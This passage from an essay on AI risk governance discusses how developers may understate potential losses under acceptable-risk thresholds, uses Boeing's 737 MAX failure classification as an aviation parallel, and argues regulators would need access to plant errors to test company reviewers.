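Developers have an incentive to underestimate the harm their mistakes could do. Under the rule *c*/(*dL*), a company that reports a tenth of the true loss can accept ten times the error probability. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on acceptable risk may also encourage companies to give artificially low estimates of the risk itself. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. They also recommend that for now the limits inform decisions about AI without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

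Broad grades make small misstatements less useful. In the illustrative scheme, a company would have to understate the loss from Result C a thousandfold to move it down a grade, and outsiders could easily challenge such a claim. Result B is closer to a boundary, so understating its loss by a factor of 20 would be enough to move it down.

Aviation shows that outside review doesn't remove the problem. Manufacturers assess how severe each failure would be, and the FAA expects them to discuss the assessment with it early on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classified an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so under that classification the software could depend on one sensor. Stricter rules for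 catastrophic failures couldn't have corrected this error, because Boeing had underestimated the harm.

Even if a regulator set the loss for Result C, the company would still supply most of the other figures. It could overstate how many errors its reviewers catch, or how dangerous it would be to wait. The regulator would need enough access to plant errors in the company's research and see how many the reviewers find, and enough expertise to judge whether those errors resemble the ones that matter.
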